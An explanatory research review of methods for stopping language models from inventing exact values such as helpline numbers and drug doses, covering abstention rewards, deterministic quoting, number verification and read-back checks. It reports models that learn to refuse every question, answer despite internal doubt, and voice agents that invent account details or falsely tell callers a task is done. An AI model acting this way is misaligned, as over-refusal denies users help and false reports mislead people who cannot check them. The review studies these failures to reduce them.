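The two-value reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL produced slightly fewer correct answers and half as many errors. Averaged over four question sets with documents, it cut Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen became more cautious. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

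The grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. The check probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would have taught the model that answering is never rewarded. Phone numbers and dates should be easier to grade, since software can compare them exactly.

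### When a model learns to decline everything

The way TruthRL calculates advantages can also teach a model to decline too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with the same three rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and "I don't know". Declining has a positive advantage in every such group, so the model declined more and more, including on questions it could have learned to answer. In the worst run, it ended up declining every question. All the responses in a group then scored 0, so every advantage was zero and further training couldn't bring the answers back. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

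The training method KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one response in a group of responses to the same question is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With this reward, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, which keeps the model out of the trap while it learns to answer. The other half use the new reward, so the model doesn't stop declining. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward. The first stage needed both rewards. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain one, the model stopped declining altogether and didn't start again in the second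 stage, because it produced no abstentions to reward.

They tested Llama on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that played no part in training:

| | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | BioASQ: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 6.5% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
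| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

A model trained with KARL gives more correct answers than one trained with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer scores 1 point, KARL is ahead on Natural Questions only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, and on BioASQ only if it loses less than about 3.4. Gao and colleagues rank the models by a reliability score that favours KARL. That is reasonable for trivia, but for a drug dose the TruthRL model, which they regard as too cautious, would do less harm.

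KARL's reward is also a poor fit for lookup-only facts. If the model guesses a clinic's number correctly once in eight attempts, an "I don't know" in that group scores as badly as a wrong number. Training then gives the model no reason to decline rather than guess on a question it usually gets wrong.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the same reward worked in one study and failed in the other. They show mathematically that this kind of collapse can happen only if answering every training question would lose points on average. Before training, Llama met this condition on Natural Questions, where it got more wrong than right, but not on CRAG with documents, where it got more right than wrong. A heavier penalty makes the condition much easier to meet. With a penalty of 9, even a model that is right 80%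 of the time loses points on average.

Che and colleagues also tested whether the damage spreads to questions that the model can answer. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. On 500 questions similar to the easy ones, its median probability of answering fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. Yet when the researchers made it answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The drop didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so penalties for bad guesses on those questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A larger model showed the same drop, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but this was a single run.

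Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, which ought to prevent such a collapse. Che and colleagues show that this pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal when the probability of answering approaches zero. They recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then using separate software to decide which answers to release. But this loses the main advantage of training, because a product without that software would release every answer.

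### Setting the reward for "I don't know"

A gentler way to adjust a model's caution is to change the reward for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one but varied it for "I don't know". They trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

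If declining earns a, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. The second column of this table applies that formula to the rewards that Jha and colleagues tried:

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
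| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

When the reward for declining was −0.5, neither model ever declined. This makes sense because a random guess among four options also averages −0.5, so declining is never better than guessing. At +0.3, Qwen cut its wrong answers to about 10% and still got nearly half the questions right, but Granite stopped answering. The formula would justify this only if Granite was never more than 65% likely to be right, so Granite probably fell into the abstention trap. A developer therefore can't copy a reward from one model to another without testing it. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

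On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never declined to answer before training, and a reward of −0.25 for declining didn't change that. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

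Training also has to discourage needless abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when declining an answerable question carried no penalty, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy dropped sharply. A 1-point penalty worked better than a half-point penalty, and the model still declined most of the unanswerable questions. For lookup-only facts, a false refusal is usually less harmful than an invented answer, but a person who needs a crisis line and gets no number may not try again.

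### Later training can undo the habit

A model goes through several rounds of post-training, and a later round can weaken what an earlier one taught. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight.

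Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, to isolate the effect of training a model to reason step by step. On average, the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often when they should have. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects the training had targeted, and often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in models that internally registered that a problem had no solution but answered it anyway.

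Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, since this training gives it for correct answers to questions that always have one. They found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each round of training. Abstention generally improved in the first two rounds, though not for questions with missing details, and then worsened after a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An AI company could therefore train a model to decline to answer, then train it to do maths, and release it without noticing that it had become less likely to decline.

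These models are old by now, but in the later test by Mohamadi and colleagues, reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were still among the least responsive to penalties. The Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggest that a model can be good at both reasoning and abstaining. But AA-Omniscience tests facts that a model may not know, whereas many AbstentionBench questions leave out information that the user has to supply. A model could do well on obscure facts and still calculate a dose for a dog whose weight the user hasn't given.

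### No reward depends on what the fact is for

TruthRL gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, whether the error is in a helpline number or a film title. KARL's reward depends on whether the model can answer the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains assistants that search, and bases the reward for declining mainly on the estimated chance of success. Jha and colleagues varied the reward scheme across training runs, but used the same scheme for every question within a run.

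Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to weighting errors by the harm they cause. They suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, but they trained each of their main models with a single penalty for all questions. On difficult maths problems, raising this penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased the share of problems the model declined from almost none to 34%. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a smaller model decline everything. When they trained one model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, the share of questions it declined changed by only 8 percentage points across the whole range.

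An assistant may answer questions about films and drug doses in the same conversation, so its training would need penalties that vary by question. None of these studies tested a reward that depends on the kind of fact, so the following is an inference from their arithmetic. Under the formula used for confidence targets, raising TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 99 on lookup-only facts would raise the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 99%.

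But the usual training software would often erase the difference. In the group with two abstentions and two wrong numbers, a penalty of 99 gives scores of 0, 0, −99 and −99. The average is −49.5 and the standard deviation is 49.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in every group with only two different rewards. Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, but they were rare in training.

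He and colleagues think this explains why the earlier model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) behaved much the same at every confidence target, even though its training prompt stated the target and the matching penalty. He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so a bigger penalty produces a bigger advantage. Very large penalties can then dominate training and make it unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets without changing the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

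With this method, a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49% as the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the highest target. The model could answer only about 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, and its accuracy there fell short of the target by an average of 38 points. The targets averaged 45%, so most of the answers it gave to these obscure questions were wrong.

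A more basic problem is that, even with a larger penalty, all of these rewards give full marks for a correct answer from memory, so they teach the model to improvise whenever it is likely to be right. For facts that must be looked up, the reward needs to depend on where the answer came from. VAKRA already scores some questions this way, failing correct answers that no tool result supports. A training reward could give −1 for any number from memory, +1 for a number copied from the source of record, and 0 for declining to answer.

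Suppose a model writes four responses to a request for a helpline number:

| Response | TruthRL's reward | Advantage | Source-based reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number from memory | +1 | +0.90 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong number from memory | −1 | −1.51 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Number copied from the source | +1 | +0.90 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |

Under TruthRL's reward, a lucky guess has the same advantage as a lookup. Under the source-based reward, only looking up and declining become more likely. No penalty is larger than 1, so this reward doesn't depend on the software preserving the difference between 1 and 99. The model could still learn to decline everything if it hardly ever searched during training, so developers would have to start with examples of successful lookups. They would also have to label the training questions that concern lookup-only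 facts, which again requires the list, although the products that use the model wouldn't need a copy.

### Subjects absent from training

A trained habit is useful in unknown products only if it works on subjects that weren't in the training. Some evidence is encouraging. Training Llama on general questions with KARL cut its wrong answers to biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% without losing correct ones. TruthRL reduced errors on all three question sets that it hadn't trained on, and on school maths it cut them from 16.3% to 12.7% while accuracy rose slightly. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their trade-off between errors and abstentions carried over from one set of medical questions to another.

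Transfer is less reliable when the task changes. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Gao and colleagues found that TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL avoided most of that loss but still got 26.2% of the problems wrong.

None of these tests covers phone numbers, drug doses from a label or polling dates. A habit of declining when unsure should carry over to phone numbers a model would otherwise invent but, like a confidence threshold, it may well miss a clinic's old number that the model remembers confidently. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to decline these less often. A model trained to look up every clinic's number wouldn't need to notice that a number had changed, but nobody in these studies trained a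 model to do this.

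## Keeping exact values out of the model's own words

A model that always looks things up still has to write the answer, and it can change a value while copying it. In the VAKRA tests, GPT-5.5 called the right tool with the right values but then failed to give a fully correct answer about 11 times in 100. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it. Correcting input is useful when a user makes a typo, but a dose from a regulator's label should reach the user unchanged.

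The surest way to keep a value unchanged is to never let the model write it. The model can write "You can call the pharmacy on" followed by a placeholder, and ordinary code can fill in the number from a database once the model has finished. If a model copies 99.9% of phone numbers correctly and an assistant gives out a million numbers a month, about 1,000 of them will be wrong. Code that copies a stored number makes practically no such errors, and developers don't need to measure its error rate again when they replace the model.

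The model may still choose the wrong record, and the user then gets a real number for a different pharmacy. But this mistake is easier to notice than a wrong digit, because the software can display the pharmacy's name and address from the same record.

### Displaying the stored passage

Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, uses the same idea for whole passages and calls it *deterministic quoting*. Software splits the source documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference. When a user asks a question, a search finds the most relevant passages, and the model receives them with their references. The model writes a short comment and gives the reference of each passage to be quoted.

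In Invetech's basic version, the model writes out both the reference and the passage, but the software discards the model's copy of the passage because it may contain errors. The software looks up the reference and displays the stored passage in a blue box. If no stored passage has that reference, the model has invented it and the quotation is invalid.

Everything in the blue box is therefore an exact copy, but the model still writes the comment around it. Invetech compared the method with an ordinary search-based assistant built on ChatGPT 4, using 60 test items. The share of answers with hallucinations outside the box fell from 12% to 2%, and the share that answered the user's question rose from 83% to 88%. The second difference is only about three answers. Invetech expected only that quoting wouldn't make answers worse, and the test suggests that it doesn't.

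An assistant that shows exact values in a blue box can still invent a dose in the comment above it. Invetech suggests rejecting answers that don't use the quoting system. For lookup-only facts, the software could also reject any comment that contains a phone number, date or dose, since those belong in the box.

The collection may also hold several revisions of the same document, which Invetech says makes it difficult to keep references unique. If the model picks a passage from an old revision, the software will display an outdated dose exactly as written. The simplest remedy is to remove old revisions from the collection.

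A comment can also misrepresent a genuine quotation. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about patients' hospital records. A model selects relevant sentences from the record and drafts a template for the answer, and software inserts the sentences word for word. In one example, the template introduces the reasons for an emergency repair of a patient's aorta, the body's main artery. The software then inserts three sentences from the record, the last of which reports that the wound from the operation is healing well. That sentence is quoted accurately, but the template wrongly presents it as a reason for the operation.

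Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may contain hallucinations. They also had to keep answers under 75 words for a competition. When the inserted sentences exceeded the limit, a model shortened them, so the answer was no longer an exact copy. A company that shows an assistant's answers on a small screen or sends them by text message may be tempted to do the same. It would be safer to shorten the model's comment and keep the quotation exact.

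Selecting the sentences was harder than copying them. The system found only 56.8% of the sentences the competition's organisers had marked as essential, and fewer than half of the sentences it cited were essential.

### Selecting lines from a clinical guideline

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of selection. A model first picks the guideline that best fits a doctor's question. It then receives the guideline's text with every line numbered and returns the numbers of the relevant lines. Code fetches those lines and combines them into the answer.

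The researchers used three sets of questions. Doctors wrote 96 questions about short guidelines for acute care at a London hospital, such as what dose of terlipressin to give a patient bleeding from the gut. Another 50 were about longer guidelines, mostly on cancer, from an NHS trust in Somerset. GPT-4o-mini generated the remaining 500 from national guidelines published by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the NHS, and human experts reviewed them.

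Ive and colleagues compared line selection with three other methods that start from the same guideline:

- *Copying*: the model copies out the sentences that answer the question.
- *Smallest safe set*: the model copies out as few sentences as it safely can, and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or a safety-critical point.
- *Draft first*: one model answers from memory, as a junior doctor might, and a second copies out the guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft.

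A model writes out the guideline text in all three of these methods, so only line selection guarantees exact wording.

The main automatic measure was *term recall*, the share of medical terms in a reference answer that also appear in the system's answer. The table gives term recall and average answer length for GPT-OSS-120B in the first two columns and GPT-5-mini in the third.

| Method | London hospital (96 questions) | Somerset (50) | NICE (500) |
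|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | 95%, 109 words | 55%, 147 words | 94%, 441 words |
| Copying | 85%, 45 words | 52%, 41 words | 92%, 69 words |
| Smallest safe set | 82%, 45 words | 50%, 35 words | 96%, 91 words |
| Draft first | 88%, 118 words | 62%, 223 words | 97%, 193 words |

Line selection did best on the short London guidelines, and drafting first did best on the longer ones. Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft helps the second model find the right part of a long document. But the draft is an improvised answer, and it could steer the second model towards sentences that match a mistake in the draft.

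The fall from 95% to 55% for line selection may overstate how much worse the method did, because the two sets of reference answers are not comparable. Clinicians built the London answers by selecting lines from the guideline, as the method does, but wrote the Somerset answers in their own words, so a good answer could score badly for using different terms.

The two prompts also asked for different amounts of text, which complicates the comparison. Ive and colleagues describe line selection as finding the minimal set of lines, but their prompt asked for the maximum number of relevant lines and told the model to include any it was unsure about. The copying prompt asked for the minimum. The higher recall may therefore come from the instruction to include more, rather than from the use of line numbers. The length of the line-selection answers fits this explanation, since they averaged 109 words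 on the London questions, while the reference answers averaged 39.

Term recall also barely measures the main advantage of line selection, which is exact copying. It counts terms such as drugs and symptoms, so an answer with the right drug and ten times the right dose could still get full marks. These scores therefore add little to the case for exact copying, which rests on how the software works.

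Three clinicians, all of them among the researchers, rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the London questions. They could see the guidelines but not the reference answers. They judged 95.8% of the line-selection answers at least relevant, against 93.7% for the smallest safe set, and also rated how complete each answer was:

| | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
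| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |

Line selection made the better tradeoff, because an unnecessary line takes a doctor a few seconds to read, whereas a missing one can harm the patient. But the true rate of major omissions could still be about 3%, even with none in 96 answers. The ratings are also slightly puzzling, because the clinicians judged four line-selection answers irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably omits what the doctor needed to know, even if the clinicians recorded the problem as an addition.

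### Exact text with a line missing

The smallest safe set shows that an answer made up entirely of guideline text can still mislead. Its answer on treating pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, included the core treatment but left out follow-up with a cardiologist and a drug to protect the stomach. A doctor who only checked each sentence against the guideline would not have noticed these omissions.

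Designers can reduce omissions by deciding in advance which lines belong together. If a dose and its warning are in one passage, and the software displays only whole passages, the model can't select the dose without the warning. Invetech's basic system already works with whole passages, so the people who divide up the documents decide what the model can leave out. They have to divide them by hand or check the divisions carefully, because a warning may be several pages away from the dose or in a table. One of the answers about kidney stones left out a discharge criterion on the size and position of the stone, which the guideline gives in a separate table.

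The first step of the SafeLLM system prompts the model to choose exactly one guideline, or the closest one if none fits perfectly. A doctor who asks about a condition with no guideline could therefore receive exact quotations from the wrong document. For facts that must be looked up, the list of choices needs a "none of these" option that leads the assistant to abstain.

### Checking a number against its record

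Quoting whole passages doesn't suit every answer. An economist who asks how fast the Philippines grew in 2024 wants a number in a sentence. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers for this situation. The model still writes the number, but separate software checks it before the user sees it:

1. A database returns a *claim record* with an identifier, the indicator (GDP growth), the country, the year, the value, the unit and details such as the dataset's version.
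2. The model writes its sentence and puts the number inside a tag that carries the record's identifier.
3. The software finds the record and compares the two numbers under a *matching policy*, which determines how close they have to be.
4. The display adds a mark of verification if the numbers match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

Suppose the record gives growth of 5.7%. Exact matching accepts only 5.7. With rounded matching, the software rounds both the model's number and the record's number and compares the results. If the policy allows rounding to a whole number, 6 also passes, because 5.7 rounds to 6.

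Solatorio works through 5.7 and 6, but the same formula gives some less welcome results:

| Number in the tag | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 5.74 | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 6 | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4 | Warning | Warning | Verified |

If the recorded growth figure is 5.7%, a model could write 6.4% and still have it marked as verified, since both round to 6. An easy fix is for the software to round only the recorded number and require the model's number to equal the result. The model's number would then have to be 5.7 if the software rounds to one decimal place, or 6 if it rounds to a whole number.

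Exact matching, by contrast, can flag correct numbers that the model has rounded. In a working example from Solatorio, the World Bank's database gave growth as 5.69201612823412%. The model sensibly rounded this to 5.69%, and the software attached a warning. Users who keep seeing warnings beside correct numbers will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

Solatorio also allows equivalent forms, such as K for thousands, and approximate values marked with a word like "about", but he suggests that data providers may require an exact match for clinical doses. Phone numbers need an exact match too. Solatorio defines the stored value as a real number, which makes 0800 and 800 the same, so the software has to compare phone numbers as text.

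The mark shows that a record with the tag's identifier exists and that the number matches it under the policy. The model can't add the mark by writing "verified", because the display software decides which numbers get one. But the check doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. If the model writes that growth in *2023* was 5.7% and tags the number with the 2024 record, the number still passes. The confusion over whether 270 was a heading or an altitude was a similar mistake. Users can find the error by opening the record's details, but few are likely to check every number.

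The mark also doesn't show that the source is right. If the database has a clinic's old phone number, the assistant will present it as verified, and users may trust it more than they would have without the mark.

The most serious gap for lookup-only facts is that numbers without a tag still appear in the answer, unchecked. Solatorio calls the design fail-closed because no unchecked number can get a mark. But if a model invents a helpline number and leaves out the tag, the user still sees the number, and the only hint that it wasn't checked is the missing mark. Solatorio says early experiments suggest that models add tags reasonably often, but he gives no rate. He also leaves open how users respond to the marks.

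An assistant can close this gap by treating an untagged phone number or dose as an error and withholding it. It can go further and have the model write only the record's identifier, so that the software supplies the number. The number then always matches the record, and there is no need to compare them. But the model can no longer round the number naturally, which matters for economic growth but not for a phone number.

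Calculated values, such as a dose for a child's weight, need another step because no record contains the result. Solatorio leaves ratios and other derived values to future work, but proposes computing them by applying fixed formulas to the stored values. The model would then choose only the record and the formula.

### When the user has the right value

Sometimes the exact value has to come from the user, as when a caller gives a voice assistant an account number or an email address. The assistant can't look up what the caller just said, and its speech recognition software may confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", or B with D. The assistant may then open the wrong account or send a bill to a stranger, so it reads the value back to let the caller correct any mistake.

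Ordinary measures of speech recognition hide these errors. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly, although the code is useless. If a caller speaks 100 words and the software gets only the code wrong, the word error rate is 1%.

Their benchmark therefore checks names, codes, dates and amounts separately. It has 213 scenarios in which a simulated caller talks to a voice assistant about, for example, rebooking a flight. To pass on accuracy, the assistant has to leave the company's database in exactly the right state, stay faithful to its instructions and data, and say the important values correctly. A second model checks the audio for those values, because an assistant can generate the right code as text and still mispronounce it. None of the 12 systems passed more than half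 the conversations on both accuracy and the quality of the caller's experience.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) makes read-back part of the task. Its voice agent works on the billing line of an electricity company. When a caller wants bills by email, as happens in 73 of the 100 tasks, the agent must read the address on file aloud and wait for the caller to respond before changing the setting. If the agent read out the address while changing the setting, the caller would have no chance to object.

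An agent can misspell a name even when it hears the sounds correctly. The software that checks a caller's identity accepts some spellings that sound alike, but it always requires the same first letter, so a caller named Camila fails the check if the agent writes "Kamila". To catch the error, the agent would have to spell the name back to the caller, since both versions sound the same.

### Software that monitors read-back in air traffic control

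Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that controllers can catch mistakes, and researchers have built software that also checks what pilots repeat. The software has to compare meanings because pilots often shorten what they heard. For example, a controller may say "reduce one eight zero knots" and give the tower's frequency as "one one eight decimal seven zero zero", and the pilot can correctly answer "one eighty" and "one eighteen seven".

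*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, describes software that turns a controller's instruction and the pilot's read-back into a standard list of commands and values before comparing them. On real recordings from Icelandic airspace, a combination of hand-written rules and machine learning detected 81% of the read-back errors. In trials with six controllers who produced difficult errors on purpose, it detected 80%, with a false alarm rate of 11%.

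According to earlier research that Helmke and colleagues cite, controllers who guide aircraft between airports catch about 90% of read-back errors, while those in towers catch 63% and those handling approaches catch 50%. The software could be a useful addition to the best human listeners, but not a replacement for them. If a controller misses 10% of errors and the software independently misses 19%, both will miss about 2%. In practice their misses won't be fully independent, because a noisy radio channel makes listening harder for both.

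False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. Only one or two utterances in a hundred contain a read-back error. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 read-backs are wrong, and the software detects 12 of them but also flags 2% of the correct ones. About 20 of its 32 warnings would then be false. Helmke and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false. That share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic than in trials where the controllers made errors deliberately.

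Read-back errors are rare, so training examples are scarce. A presentation by SESAR, the European air traffic research partnership behind the project, reports that 7.7 hours of recordings yielded only 87. The researchers considered this too few for training, so they generated 79,000 artificial errors.

Newer systems use language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,140 pairs of messages from Chinese airspace. The system labelled each reply as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a read-back, and was right 91% of the time. A version with a smaller model was right 88% of the time and took 3.2 seconds per message, which might be fast enough to warn a controller before the aircraft responds. But people had transcribed the recordings, so the test didn't include speech recognition errors. The researchers had also made most of the read-back errors by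 altering correct replies.

When the system detects an error, it also proposes a corrected read-back by copying the controller's instruction and moving the aircraft's call sign to the end. No model rewrites the altitude or heading, so this is much like deterministic quoting. Deng and colleagues report that it corrected 97% of the faulty read-backs. That percentage probably leaves out errors the system missed. It covers 284 incorrect read-backs, but the test set contained only 268, so the researchers seem to have counted the replies that the system labelled as faulty.

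Working directly from audio is harder. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a model that both transcribes speech and extracts call signs, commands and values. It caught a pilot who answered an instruction to descend to flight level 110 with "one three zero". This was one of only two case studies, and in a separate test the model extracted every item correctly in just 21 of 56 samples. Chung attributes much of this to inconsistent labels in the test data. Chung also cites a 2024 study in which people judged read-backs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for an automated system.

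### Reading back an invented number

All of these monitors compare the reply with the instruction, so they catch transmission errors. They would have missed the controller's mistake of saying heading 200 instead of 050, because the pilot repeated 200 correctly.

If a voice assistant invents a phone number, having the user read it back can't reveal the mistake, even if the user repeats all nine digits correctly. The assistant has to compare the number with the source of record before saying it aloud.

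Inserting a stored number is also harder in speech than in text. Some voice assistants have a language model that writes text and a separate program that reads it aloud, so software can insert the number between the two steps. *Speech-to-speech* models produce audio directly, leaving no text for the software to fill in. The four best systems in Meyer and colleagues' test were all speech-to-speech models. A company that uses one could have a separate program speak the number, or could text it to the caller.

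### What a locked tool can't prevent

Meyer and colleagues also show the limits of controlling a model through its tools. Their agent has 16 tools, and those that open a customer's account don't work until the caller has given an account number, a full name and another detail, such as a postcode. If the check fails, the software doesn't indicate which detail was wrong. But Meyer and colleagues observe that withholding facts "cannot prevent the model from inventing" them. An agent without access to the account can still tell the caller that the balance is $84 or that the postcode was wrong.

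The researchers tested 14 voice systems in 4,200 simulated calls and counted 3,798 after excluding those affected by faults in the benchmark. The agents kept to the access rule in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict. The rule barred them from using account tools or disclosing account details before verifying the caller, but the researchers don't report separately how often an agent invented something. An agent could also pass without verifying the caller if it used no account tools and disclosed no account details.

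The agents did much worse once they had to act. They made exactly the required changes to the account in 54.8% of calls. The best system, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of its calls with every requirement met, and the worst completed 17.3%. With a television playing in the background, the average fell to 8.6%, partly because agents answered the broadcast. All the researchers work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform. A language model graded the calls, and the researchers' own audit found that it wrongly failed more calls than it wrongly passed, so the true completion rates may be somewhat higher.

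No system solved three of the tasks, even though the agents copied the number in them correctly. The caller was behind on an instalment plan but had no overdue bills. The account tool reports only overdue bills, so it returned zero, and the agents repeated the zero without checking the tool for instalment plans. Both deterministic quoting and Proof-Carrying Numbers would have accepted that zero because it matched the tool's output. To prevent the mistake, the company would have to label the field "overdue bills, excluding instalment plans", or have the software show both amounts together.

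Callers rarely have a way to notice such errors. In 54.2% of the 2,072 calls where the simulated caller considered its goal met, the agent had failed. An agent can say "your payment is recorded" when it has recorded the wrong amount or nothing, and the caller can't see the record. A model's report that something is done deserves less trust than a nurse's in a closed-loop exchange, so software should give the confirmation instead. For example, a text message generated from the payment record would show the caller what the company had recorded.

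## Whether assistants look things up when they should

A stored number or an exact quotation protects the user only if the assistant consults the source. Confidence-based designs let the model decide whether to do that, while a list of lookup-only facts requires it for everything on the list. The choice between these designs depends on how well models decide, which researchers can measure by giving a model a search tool and recording when it uses it.

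### An audit of five commercial models

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) audited five models in October 2026 using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half are about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, all five models had finished training by then, so a model with a search tool should look up the news details and answer the familiar questions directly. A model can also abstain on any question by choosing "not enough information".

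Two scores summarize the results, each an average of points per question that runs from −1 to 1. The *Net Awareness Score* covers the news questions. A model gains a point when it searches and answers correctly, and gets zero when it searches but doesn't reach the right answer. It loses a point when it doesn't search, even if it abstains, unless it answers correctly and gives a sound reason, which scores zero. The *Knowledge Integrity Score* covers the familiar questions. A model gains a point for a correct, well-reasoned answer without a search, and loses one for searching or abstaining.

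GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well on both kinds of question. They searched on 92% and 90% of the news questions, and each searched on only two of the 200 familiar ones. Each got 83% of the news questions right. Their awareness scores were 0.72 and 0.73.

Mistral Small was just as restrained on familiar questions, but its awareness score was −0.51. It searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although 38 of those searches led to the right answer. On the other 152 questions, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. Pathirage and Srijomkwan caution that a model may abstain out of general habit, but that seems unlikely here because Mistral hardly ever abstained on the familiar questions. It apparently had some signal that it lacked the answer, but didn't search for it.

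Software could fix part of this by running a search whenever the model abstains without one. If those searches led to a right answer about 85% of the time, as searches did for GPT-5 mini and Grok, Mistral's accuracy on the news questions would rise from 42% to about 82%. But the fix wouldn't affect Mistral's 20 wrong answers, because it gave them without abstaining, and a wrong answer about a phone number can send a customer to a stranger.

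### Words that trigger a search

More than half of the news questions contained an explicit sign that the answer was recent, such as a year, "November", "latest" or "current". Only one of the 200 familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan therefore split the news questions by whether they contained such a cue:

| | Searched, with cue | Searched, without cue | Awareness, with cue | Awareness, without cue |
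|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

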